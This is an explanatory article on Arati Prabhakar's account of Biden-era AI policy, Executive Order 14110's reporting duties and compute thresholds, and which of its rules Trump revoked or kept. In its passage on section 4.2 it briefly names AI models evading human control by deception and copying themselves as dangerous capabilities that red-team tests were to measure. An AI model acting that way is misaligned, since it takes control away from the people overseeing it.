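# Arati Prabhakar's Account of Biden's AI Policy, and What Became of It

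## Prabhakar's job and the Biden AI policies

Arati Prabhakar is an American applied physicist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from October 3, 2022 to January 20, 2025. In that post she was President Joe Biden's chief adviser on science and technology, with cabinet rank. After earning a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, she went to Washington on a congressional fellowship, and in 1986 she joined the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. At 34 she became head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory, where she served from 1993 to 1997. She then spent about fifteen years in Silicon Valley, mostly in venture capital, before returning to DARPA as its director from 2012 to 2017.

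OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after Prabhakar took over at OSTP, and AI soon filled much of her agenda. The Biden administration's AI policy came to include a statement of principles, a set of promises from companies and a long executive order. The three had quite different legal force. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In her last weeks in the job, Prabhakar gave interviews about what the policy had achieved. How much of this was her own work depends on what her office could do.

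### What OSTP can and cannot do

Congress created OSTP in 1976 to advise the president and coordinate science and technology work across the government. The office can draft policy, convene people and try to persuade them, but it does not control any agency's budget and cannot issue regulations that bind companies.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI at OSTP under Trump in 2025, says in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that OSTP has no formal power and has usually played "little brother" to the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military affairs. Ball says OSTP's staff gain influence by being useful in meetings and by "holding the pen", because whoever keeps a draft decides between agencies' conflicting comments on it. Ball had heard that OSTP had about 150 staff under Biden, compared with 25 or 30 when Ball left, and thinks the smaller office did more.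 Ball is not a neutral judge of that comparison, but the point about formal power is consistent with the Biden administration's own documents.

The best evidence is the text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden set up a White House AI Council to oversee the order's implementation, with the deputy chief of staff for policy as chair. The OSTP director was one of 28 officials listed as members. A second council, on the government's own use of AI, had the head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) as chair and Prabhakar as vice chair. Elsewhere, the order mostly mentions the OSTP director as someone other officials must consult.

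The largest task Biden gave to OSTP alone concerned synthetic DNA. Companies sell genetic sequences made to order, and AI might help a customer design a dangerous one. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework for screening both the sequences and the buyers, but it could only "encourage" sellers to adopt it. The pressure came from agencies that fund life-science research, which had a further 180 days to require the researchers they fund to buy from sellers who follow the framework.

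OSTP's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights gained force in a similar way. The office published it in October 2022, a day after Prabhakar arrived, so her predecessors did the work. A year later, in Cuéllar and Prabhakar's *The Future of AI Governance* (2023), a public conversation at the Carnegie Endowment, she described it as a statement of what the nation values. The Blueprint was not binding, but Biden then told OMB to draw on it when setting minimum practices for federal agencies, which must follow OMB.

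Much of the rest of Prabhakar's job was bringing people together. In the week Hendrix interviewed her for *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, she gathered agency heads and members of Congress for an event on AI research for public purposes. One of her deputies, principal deputy chief technology officer Karen Kornbluh, led the order's implementation, according to Silicon Flatirons' biographical note *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. Prabhakar was therefore a senior participant with an unusually good view of the policy, but not its sole author. Biden, OMB and the Commerce Department made the decisions with legal effect.

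### The ChatGPT demonstration

Prabhakar's most direct influence was probably on Biden personally. Levy (2024) reports in a WIRED profile, *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, that she took a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 and showed Biden what ChatGPT could do. MIT Technology Review has dated the demonstration to 2022.

The prompts used in the demonstration support WIRED's March date. In the full interview, which the newsletter Ben's Bites reprinted, Prabhakar recalled that Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen the National Medal of Arts and had joked about a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey. Her team built the demonstration on that case. *Remarks on Presenting the National Medal of Arts and the National Humanities Medal* (2023), the transcript of Biden's speech, includes the joke. The ceremony took place on March 21, 2023, so the demonstration came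 after that date and, if WIRED has the month right, in the last ten days of March.

The team asked ChatGPT to explain the lawsuit to a first grader, write a Supreme Court brief about it, and then turn it into a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the Oval Office desk. Prabhakar says Biden was amazed. She then explained that such models are computer systems that people train on data and use to make statistical predictions.

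Levy presents the demonstration as the start of the process that led to the executive order, which Biden signed about seven months later. Prabhakar claimed less, saying that Biden already knew about AI and that the main change was in "his sense of urgency". This is one adviser's recollection of a president's state of mind, and it is plausible, but ChatGPT was already a public sensation and the White House would have faced pressure to act even without the demonstration.

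### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order, which ran to some 20,000 words, on October 30, 2023. Prabhakar told Levy that it was deliberately broad because fraud, weapons risks, discrimination and job losses would reach different people at different times, and laws already existed to deal with some of these problems. Most of the order's sentences instruct a federal official to do something by a deadline. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, accordingly classes the order as applying mainly to government.

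The main exception is section 4.2. There Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts make biological or similar weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards.

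A company in this class had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attackers;
- who held the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm, and what the company had done in response.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself. Section 4.2 required disclosure, but it set no pass mark and gave no official the power to hold back a release. The order also did not require licences for advanced models, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported.

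Commerce was to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered. In the meantime the order set a threshold by the amount of computation in training: more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences. A common approximation shows where that line falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments on which a model trains. The factor of 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold, so this test did not require its developer to report. Training a model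 with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, so its developer had to report.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines were in one data center, had fast enough links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. Real training runs use well under the theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic.

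Counting operations is useful because a company can estimate the total before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Its weakness is that the same ability gets cheaper to achieve. Prabhakar made this point herself two weeks after the signing, in her remarks for Cuéllar and Prabhakar. MosaicML had spent $450,000 on a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million, and developers could adapt open models to a specialty for as little as $100. She described the reporting duty modestly, as a way for the government to know when someone is training a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. A high threshold is enough for that purpose, but it would miss a smaller model made dangerous by better engineering unless Commerce kept revising the threshold, as the order required.

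In September 2024, Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reporting. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later, so the permanent reporting system never took effect under Biden.

The order gave most of its work on testing to NIST, Prabhakar's old agency. NIST had 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development, a companion for generative AI to its existing risk-management framework, and procedures for red-teaming. It also had to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST to take on much of this. Prabhakar thought testing was a basic need, and compared AI in 2023 to medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a potion and no one knew what it would do. Companies could still ignore the results, since NIST was to promote "consensus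 industry standards", which are optional. WIRED's profile therefore goes too far in crediting the order with mandating safety standards.

Federal agencies had less choice about their own use of AI. OMB had 150 days to issue guidance, after which each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would have to follow minimum practices such as checking data quality, testing for discrimination and letting people appeal to a human. In Prabhakar's example, an agency that wanted software to help decide who gets welfare benefits would have to deal with bias and build in an appeal before switching the system on. The rules did not cover military and intelligence systems, and Biden asked for a separate memorandum on them.

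On civil rights and jobs, the order produced mostly reports and guidance. It told the Labor Department to publish good practice for employers and guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The housing department had to explain how existing law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons. Biden's economic advisers had to study the effect on the labor market. The order only encouraged action by independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which the president does not direct in the way he directs departments.

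The National Science Foundation had 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for scientists who cannot afford what companies have. It also had to fund at least four new AI institutes on top of the existing 25. An executive order cannot appropriate money, and Prabhakar told Levy that the government was not investing enough. She wanted Congress to pass a plan to put roughly $3 billion into the research resource.

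In that interview, published in spring 2024, she said agencies were meeting the order's deadlines, including all the 90-day ones. The company reports were due at 90 days.

### The voluntary commitments

Leading AI developers began making separate commitments to the White House in July 2023, before the executive order. The commitments covered safety, security and trustworthiness, and included testing models before release. Fifteen companies had signed up by November, when Prabhakar listed the commitments and the executive order as different actions. No law required companies to join or punished them for falling short.

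The order mentions these commitments only in its section on diplomacy, where Biden asks the State Department to encourage other countries to support similar ones. It does not make them binding. Press accounts that call the whole order voluntary confuse it with the commitments, which is understandable because both dealt with red-teaming and most of what NIST wrote for industry was optional. But the order legally required developers above the threshold to report their test results, whether or not they had made any commitments to the White House.

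Prabhakar did not always draw the line clearly herself. In the interview that Ben's Bites reprinted, Levy asked whether the strategy was to impose rules on the government, leave the private sector without mandates and hope that companies would follow because the government is a big customer. She agreed that this could help, and added that laws against discrimination in hiring and lending already applied to companies that use AI. She did not mention the reporting duty, the only part of the order that directly imposed a new requirement on companies building the most powerful models.

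## What Prabhakar said as she left office

In her last two months in office, Prabhakar spoke about AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on November 20, 2024, and at George Washington University on January 14, 2025. In early December 2024, MIT Technology Review published James O'Donnell's exit interview with her, *What the departing White House chief tech advisor has to say on AI*. The universities' accounts of the talks contain little about the companies that build frontier models and more about what happens to people when a bank, a hospital or a fraudster uses AI.

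An outgoing official is a good source on what an administration wanted, which problems it put first and why. She is much less reliable on whether its policies worked, because she has a record to defend and many of the results arrive after she has gone. An earlier example is from June 2024, when Prabhakar told Hendrix that finishing Executive Order 14110 had helped American officials in their talks with the European Union, and that the EU's AI Act had come out "somewhat more harmonized" as a result. Her remark is first-hand evidence that the White House wanted the two sets of rules to fit together, but evidence that the order changed the Act would have to come from the Europeans who negotiated it.

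### The talks at MIT and George Washington

Prabhakar gave the MIT talk fifteen days after the election, to nearly 300 people, at an event hosted by a working group on manufacturing. She focused on cancer prevention, climate change and AI. *A vision for U.S. science success* (Dizikes, 2024) covers the AI portion in one short paragraph. Prabhakar saw both promise and cause for concern, and thought it was time for "active steps" toward AI that "allows people to do more and earn more".

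Her call for active steps is hardly a policy on its own, but she had explained the thinking behind it to Hendrix in June. New technology has sometimes let workers produce more and earn more, and has sometimes hollowed out their jobs or eliminated them. Generative AI was now reaching creative work that people had assumed no computer could do. Some employers were also using AI to watch their staff in ways she thought could dehumanize a job. She wanted workers and unions to help decide how AI enters the workplace. Executive Order 14110 had produced mostly studies and guidance on this subject, so her call is best read as describing work still to do.

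Prabhakar said more about AI at George Washington University, in her last public event in the job, six days before she left. The setting was friendly, and the university's president, Ellen Granberg, a longtime friend, questioned her after the talk. According to GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025), she built the talk around contrasting pictures of the country's future. In the dark version, AI carries bias into housing, lending, criminal justice and health care. Someone tracks every click, fraud is so common that people stop trusting one another, and nobody has any protection from prying governments, including their own.

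She then named three safeguards that she said the administration had already put in place:

- Banks that use algorithms to process loan and mortgage applications must explain why they turn an applicant down.
- Health care providers must make sure that AI systems used in diagnosis do not put patients at risk by discriminating.
- Under a new rule from the Federal Trade Commission, nobody may defraud consumers by using AI to pose as a bank, another business or a government agency.

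The wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so it can't support a close legal reading. All three safeguards apply to whoever uses AI on a member of the public, and none applies to a company for building a powerful model. GW Today's article doesn't mention the executive order or the voluntary commitments. Prabhakar or the reporter may simply have picked situations a general audience would recognize, but the omission is consistent with her earlier answer to Levy, which also left out the order's reporting duty.

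The list is good evidence of which protections she thought worth naming as she left office, but not of how many rejected borrowers received an explanation they could use, or whether any hospital found and fixed a biased system.

Prabhakar hoped AI would help develop new drugs in months instead of decades, provide teaching tools that narrow gaps between pupils, and improve weather forecasts. She said these benefits depended on the country getting AI right, by which she meant gaining efficiency "without eroding the core values that we have as a society".

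### What she thought remained to be done

In *The State of US AI Innovation and Readiness*, a public conversation at the Washington think tank Brookings on July 30, 2024, Prabhakar explained the promise of drugs in months in detail.

Prabhakar said the hope for faster drug design comes from models trained on biological data, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, rather than from chatbots that have read many research papers. But to design a molecule that works inside a human body, developers also need clinical data. Pharmaceutical companies hold much of it, in records of their successful trials and their far more numerous failures, and do not share it. Faster design would also achieve little if approval took as long as before. ARPA-H, a health research agency that Biden created, was therefore putting together a program in which the Food and Drug Administration might accept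 AI models as a way into a quicker approval process, perhaps starting with models that predict whether a compound is toxic. The prospect of quicker approval was making the companies more willing to find a way for models to train on their data.

So in mid-2024 the forecast depended on a regulator and a group of competing companies changing how they worked, and the program meant to persuade them was still being prepared. Prabhakar also said that the tools for designing better cancer drugs will also make biosecurity harder. She wanted the agency to build in safeguards as it developed these tools, because she thought people discover the real risks of AI largely by building and using systems.

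Prabhakar was most specific about the gap in public funding. She told Brookings that the federal government was spending $3 billion or $4 billion a year on AI research, about 2 percent of the almost $200 billion it spent on research of all kinds. The National Security Commission on AI had proposed $32 billion a year, and a Senate working group had endorsed that figure. Prabhakar called this the right direction and thought the share, about 16 percent of current federal research spending, was about right. She said the computing for a single leading model already cost around a billion dollars. At the same event, Erwin Gianchandani of the National Science Foundation said that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource had $30 million, while the task force that designed the resource had estimated that it needed around $2.6 billion over five or six years.

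Prabhakar argued for public money on the grounds that even the richest technology companies will eventually drop research that does not lead to profit. At MIT in November she said, "Capital moves when you can see profit and growth." She had once been chief technology officer of a publicly traded company, where every management meeting was about that quarter's numbers and she could improve them only by spending less on research.

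Prabhakar thought the research the government had to support included the science of knowing whether an AI system can be trusted. Developers had put huge amounts of data and computing into models whose workings nobody could see, with astonishing results, but she told Brookings that trust in the models did not yet have a solid foundation. She had explained to Hendrix what trust would mean. Clinical trials are imperfect, but they establish that a drug is safe and effective enough for patients with a particular disease. A language model likewise needs to be good enough for a particular job, and giving medical advice is a very different job from suggesting ideas for poems.

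This probably also explains why, shortly before the election, she was uninterested in the way Sam Altman and others benchmark models against human intelligence, as Haddad (2024) reports in *Arati Prabhakar, Director, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*. A general comparison with people does little to help someone who wants to know whether a system is fit for a given use.

In the spring of 2023, officials had wondered what the first large-scale harm from generative AI would be. By June 2024, Prabhakar thought it was sexual images of real people, mostly women and girls, made without their consent. Such images existed before, but image generators had made them trivially easy to produce. The White House asked companies to act because that was the quickest route. Some payment processors, for instance, already had terms that barred them from handling payments for such images but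 weren't enforcing them. She found the response encouraging, but the request wasn't binding, and she still wanted Congress to pass laws on privacy and other AI harms.

Prabhakar was less forthcoming about state laws. An audience member at Brookings asked about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. Prabhakar took no position on the bill, replying that the federal government was on the right track and that legislation was still needed.

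### How Ben Buchanan's account differs

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser for AI, was also looking back at the time, but he emphasized different subjects. He worked for the White House chief of staff and had earlier been director for technology and national security on the National Security Council. In *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) on December 9, 2024, he talked mostly about chips, electricity, China and the national security agencies. He mentioned health care, hiring and housing in one sentence, about the scope of the executive order.

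Buchanan pointed mainly to the National Security Memorandum on AI, which Biden signed in October 2024. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, radar, space flight and the internet, so the government understood and could shape those technologies. But private companies had paid for frontier AI, so officials had very little control over what the companies released, and many understood the technology less well than their predecessors had understood earlier inventions. In the memorandum, Biden told agencies to start using the new general-purpose systems and not to assume that their long experience with older, narrower AI was enough.

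Prabhakar and Buchanan gave electricity different priority. In June Prabhakar told Hendrix that data centers were a real and growing problem but still a fairly small part of national consumption, and that forecasts of their growth were very uncertain. In December Buchanan singled out power as the thing to fix, and was not really worried about whether the United States had the money, chips or data for AI. Both wanted the new power to be clean. This is more a difference of emphasis than a dispute, since six months had passed and the president had instructed Buchanan to study the subject.

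Prabhakar and Buchanan also described the AI Safety Institute differently. Neither university's account of Prabhakar's talks mentions the institute, but in June 2024 she had told Hendrix that its director, Elizabeth Kelly, was "off to a great start" but would need far more money. Prabhakar, a former head of NIST, saw the institute's job as developing benchmarks, standards and methods for judging whether advanced AI is safe and effective, which she called an extremely hard problem. Buchanan presented it as a way for companies to draw on government expertise. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the institute examine models before release, and employees at AI companies had told him that they knew little about where AI meets biology, a subject the government had long studied. The two descriptions are compatible, but they imply different tests of success, because Buchanan's requires only that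 companies keep bringing the institute their models, while Prabhakar's also requires the institute to work out how to measure them.

Buchanan repeatedly called the administration's approach "non-regulatory", which is accurate for the institute but not for the order's reporting duty. He put it this way because the incoming president had promised to revoke the order, and he wanted to show that much of the work was technical and bipartisan. He predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump, and thought disagreement was more likely over how domestic agencies dealt with AI. He was also quite confident that both teams wanted a single technical standard, because companies kept saying they did not want fifty in the United States and 193 around the world. Trump revoked the order 42 days later, though Buchanan's forecast was about the direction of policy rather than that one document.

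Buchanan said that agencies had completed all of the order's tasks on time, and Prabhakar had said the same of the earlier deadlines. Neither adviser is an independent witness, since both were answering for the same work, but their claims are easy to check against published documents. So are their claims about hiring. Prabhakar told Hendrix that she was "particularly passionate" about bringing AI specialists into government and that the call for applicants had drawn a huge number of exciting résumés. Buchanan later said that many agencies had together hired probably more than a thousand people in 2023 and 2024.

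That figure comes from ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. Buchanan disclosed that he was by then advising Anthropic and other AI companies. A year out of office, he was proudest of the controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which the administration introduced in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. He regretted not moving faster. He would have restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, well before December 2024, and would have chosen a better technical measure of which chips to ban. He also thought the more aggressive option would have been to ban nearly all sales of chip-making equipment to China instead of negotiating with the Dutch and the Japanese. He said that even a large lead in computing only buys time, and that "we get zero points" if the government fails to use it.

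Prabhakar's public concern that autumn was still research, according to *Former White House science advisor warns of lasting damage from Trump-era research cuts* (Hughes, 2025), a report from an October forum at Harvard.

Buchanan did return to the part of the executive order that Prabhakar had tended to leave out. He considered managing rare but catastrophic risks, such as bioterrorism, a core purpose of government, and he stood by the requirement that companies hand over their safety test results. He now called it "our regulation" and cited one chief executive's estimate that complying took about one employee-day a year, which is evidence that the burden was light for at least one company. He said the requirement had also brought benefits, but gave no example of anything the government had learned from the results.

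## Which orders and rules were revoked and which were kept

A policy's legal form determines how quickly a new president can undo it. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, and an agency head can withdraw guidance almost as fast. Undoing a formal regulation usually takes much longer, because the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that will hold up in court. Only Congress can repeal a statute. Most of Biden's AI policy was an executive order and guidance, so Trump could undo it easily.

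Revoking an order does not by itself cancel what agencies did under it. Regulations that agencies issued under powers from Congress stay in force, and officials whom agencies appointed keep their jobs, until someone takes a further step. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) notes that the repeal of Executive Order 14110 left the agencies' actions for later review.

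### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it as the 59th of 78 items. In the opening section, Trump accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and gave diversity programs, border policy and climate policy as examples. He did not mention AI there, so the phrase is weak evidence of what he disliked about the AI order.

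The clearest casualty was the duty on frontier developers to report their training runs and safety tests, since no finished regulation supported it.

Trump also told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum, including the October 2024 memorandum on AI, which Buchanan had treated as central. In June 2026 Trump sent the national security agencies his own memorandum. In it, he called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and told agencies to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Biden had also wanted these agencies to adopt commercial AI faster.

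Three days after the revocation, Trump explained his objections to the AI policy in an order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in the Federal Register. He wrote that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The new policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He did not identify which of Biden's provisions he considered barriers or social agendas.

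Three of Trump's advisers were to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". This meant an agency still had to follow the public procedure for undoing a regulation. In the meantime, it was to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

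The notes to the U.S. Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* attribute the revocation of Executive Order 14110 to the order of January 20, and the January 23 order already calls it "revoked". Some later accounts, including Holland & Knight's *Federal AI Legislation and Regulation* and Trump's own order of December 2025, credit the January 23 order instead.

### How federal agencies may use AI

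Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on AI in government, one on using it and one on buying it. Russell Vought, Trump's budget director, issued the replacements on April 3, 2025, ten days late. The White House said they removed "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions", according to ML Strategies (2025). In the Action Plan that July, the administration described the new memorandum on use as "reducing onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration".

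In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Biden's budget director, Young (2024), told every agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and follow minimum safeguards where AI affected people's rights or safety. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) kept all three requirements but merged Young's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one called "high-impact".

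OMB was not free to drop everything, which is one reason for the continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance, and a later statute, the Advancing American AI Act, required the inventories. Trump had also signed an order on trustworthy federal AI in his first term. The chief AI officers are better evidence that the new administration found something of Biden's worth keeping, because Biden created the post. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings.

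Most of the safeguards also remain. Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it, assess its likely effects and have someone outside the development team review that assessment. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it and give those affected a chance to appeal to a human. If an agency can't meet these conditions, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Young had already required agencies to publish a summary of each waiver, although Brookings presents public disclosure of waivers as an addition by Vought.

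*5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) identifies two substantive losses. Young had told agencies to correct disparities that reduced equity, even if they were lawful, whereas Vought asks them to address only unlawful discrimination. Trump separately told the government to stop relying on disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a practice can be discriminatory if it harms one group more than others, whatever its author intended. This weakens the protection considerably for AI, because a model can disadvantage a group without using race or sex as an input.

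Vought also dropped the requirement in Young's memorandum that agencies tell people when AI led to a decision against them, such as a denial of benefits. In Prabhakar's example of software that helps decide who gets welfare, an applicant can still appeal but may not know that software was involved. Friedler and Selbst argue that without notice, people don't know enough to contest a decision effectively. Vought removed a general right to opt out of AI in favor of a human where practicable, and kept something like it only for pilot programs.

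Vought also loosened how agencies decide which systems the safeguards cover. Both memoranda list uses that count as high-stakes unless an official decides otherwise. Young reserved that decision for the chief AI officer, who had to base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Vought lets another "appropriate agency official" decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB can request the decision. He also exempted small, temporary pilots from the safeguards.

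Young had given agencies until December 1, 2024 to meet the safeguards or switch the systems off, and Vought's replacement memo gave them until April 3, 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies and found that some had complied, while others, including the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department, were still working on it. Those two departments do much of the immigration and law enforcement work where Vought presumes that AI is high-impact. FedScoop also found that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from particular systems, which removes the duty to comply. An agency may have good reason to remove the label, since a system counts as high-impact only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision.

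Vought presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening for federal jobs is high-impact. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The safeguards remain in the policy, but fewer systems may have to meet them.

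Vought tightened one part of the Biden administration's guidance on buying AI. Young had advised agencies to consider contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial models on government data without permission, and Vought required such terms for non-public data. In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to make sure that their contracts for language models require compliance with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. By the same date, agencies also had to give staff a way to report outputs that violate either principle. The Trump administration is using the buying power that Prabhakar thought could influence companies, but for a different purpose.

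### The AI Action Plan and the shared research computers

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 proposed federal actions in it, covering innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The plan binds nobody until the president or an agency acts on it, but it is the best single statement of what the administration wanted in place of Biden's program.

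Parts of Trump's AI plan continued Biden's work. It called for research on how to understand and control AI models, which is close to the science of trust that Prabhakar wanted the government to fund. Its proposals on synthetic DNA were stricter than Biden's. Trump had told OSTP in May 2025 to revise or replace its framework for screening DNA orders. In the plan, his advisers proposed requiring every institution with federal research money to use sellers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation.

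The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) also survived. The National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 because of Biden's order, but could continue it without the order as long as it had money and partners. In the plan, the administration proposed a "lean and sustainable" organization to run it for more researchers, but did not say how much this would cost. Keeping the pilot is a much smaller achievement than building the full resource Prabhakar had asked Congress to fund.

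Hughes reports that at Harvard in October 2025, Prabhakar described frozen projects, thousands of departures from federal research agencies and pressure on universities as an "assault on the public investment in research". The damage to the country's future worried her even more than the immediate harm.

On the day of the Action Plan, six months after revoking Executive Order 14110, Trump also revoked an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on January 14, 2025.

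| Policy | What happened | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | January 20, 2025 |
| Reporting duty for frontier developers | Ended with the order | January 20, 2025 |
| OMB memoranda on using and buying AI | Replaced | April 3, 2025 |
| Chief AI officers and AI inventories | Kept | April 3, 2025 |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI decision | Dropped | April 3, 2025 |
| Biden's order on AI infrastructure | Revoked | July 23, 2025 |
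| NAIRR pilot | Kept, with a plan to extend it | July 23, 2025 |

### The three safeguards Prabhakar named

The safeguards Prabhakar listed at George Washington University in January 2025 were outside this process because none of them depended on Executive Order 14110. Most were cases of agencies applying older laws to AI. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* had set out how agencies could do this in June 2024.

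Her first example, that banks must explain why an algorithm led them to reject a loan, comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which has entitled rejected applicants to the specific reasons since the 1970s. The act does not mention algorithms and applies equally to decisions by loan officers. In 2022 and 2023, before Biden signed the AI order, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under Biden issued two guidance documents telling lenders that using a model too complex to explain did not excuse them from giving reasons. A later director can withdraw such guidance, but the duty remains unless Congress changes the law. GW Today reported Prabhakar as saying that banks are "now required" to give explanations, which makes the duty sound new.

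The health care safeguard was newer and more specific. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a regulation under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It bars providers that take federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes AI but also simple scoring charts. HHS had proposed a version of this in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Providers must make "reasonable efforts" to find tools that use traits such as race or sex as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. This duty is weaker than ensuring that no patient is harmed, and it took effect only on May 1, 2025, more than three months after Prabhakar spoke.

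It is also the safeguard most exposed to a change of policy. HHS removed earlier protections against discrimination in health care in 2020, under Trump, and restored them in 2024, under Biden. It could remove them again through the same procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the focus of federal policy on health AI had moved from reducing risk toward rapid development and use. Officials could also leave the regulation in force but put little effort into enforcing it.

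Prabhakar's description of the Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule was the least exact of the three, at least as GW Today reported it. The rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a business or a government agency. Its text does not mention AI, and it applies equally to a fraudster who uses a cloned voice and one who sends a letter with a forged logo. The commission began work on it in 2021. The rule mainly strengthened the available remedies, since the commission can now ask a court for civil penalties and for money to repay victims. In early 2024 the commission also proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes as a reason, but it had not adopted that extension when Prabhakar spoke. Under Trump, the commission continued to treat the rule as useful, and in April 2025 it publicized the cases it had brought in the rule's first year.

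So Prabhakar was right that the law protected people in all three situations. The protections outlasted the revocation because they rested on statutes, and two also on regulations. But they are little evidence of what the Biden administration's main AI order achieved, since they would probably have existed without it.

### Congress and the fight over state laws

Prabhakar had also wanted new statutes, and Congress passed one on the harm that had worried her most in 2024, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Trump signed that law, the Take It Down Act, on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing such images a federal crime, whether they are real or AI-generated, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal requirement took effect a year later.

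Congress was much less willing to stop the states from passing AI laws. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump then turned to executive power, saying in November that he would block state and local officials who tried to regulate AI. A leaked draft order would punish states for doing so.

Prabhakar objected that week in a Fast Company interview, excerpted in Briefly's *'Huge red flag'*. She said the federal government had not taken "even the minimal actions" to protect children from AI, although both parties broadly supported them. She said that telling states to leave the matter to Washington and then opposing every measure there "just makes no sense whatsoever".

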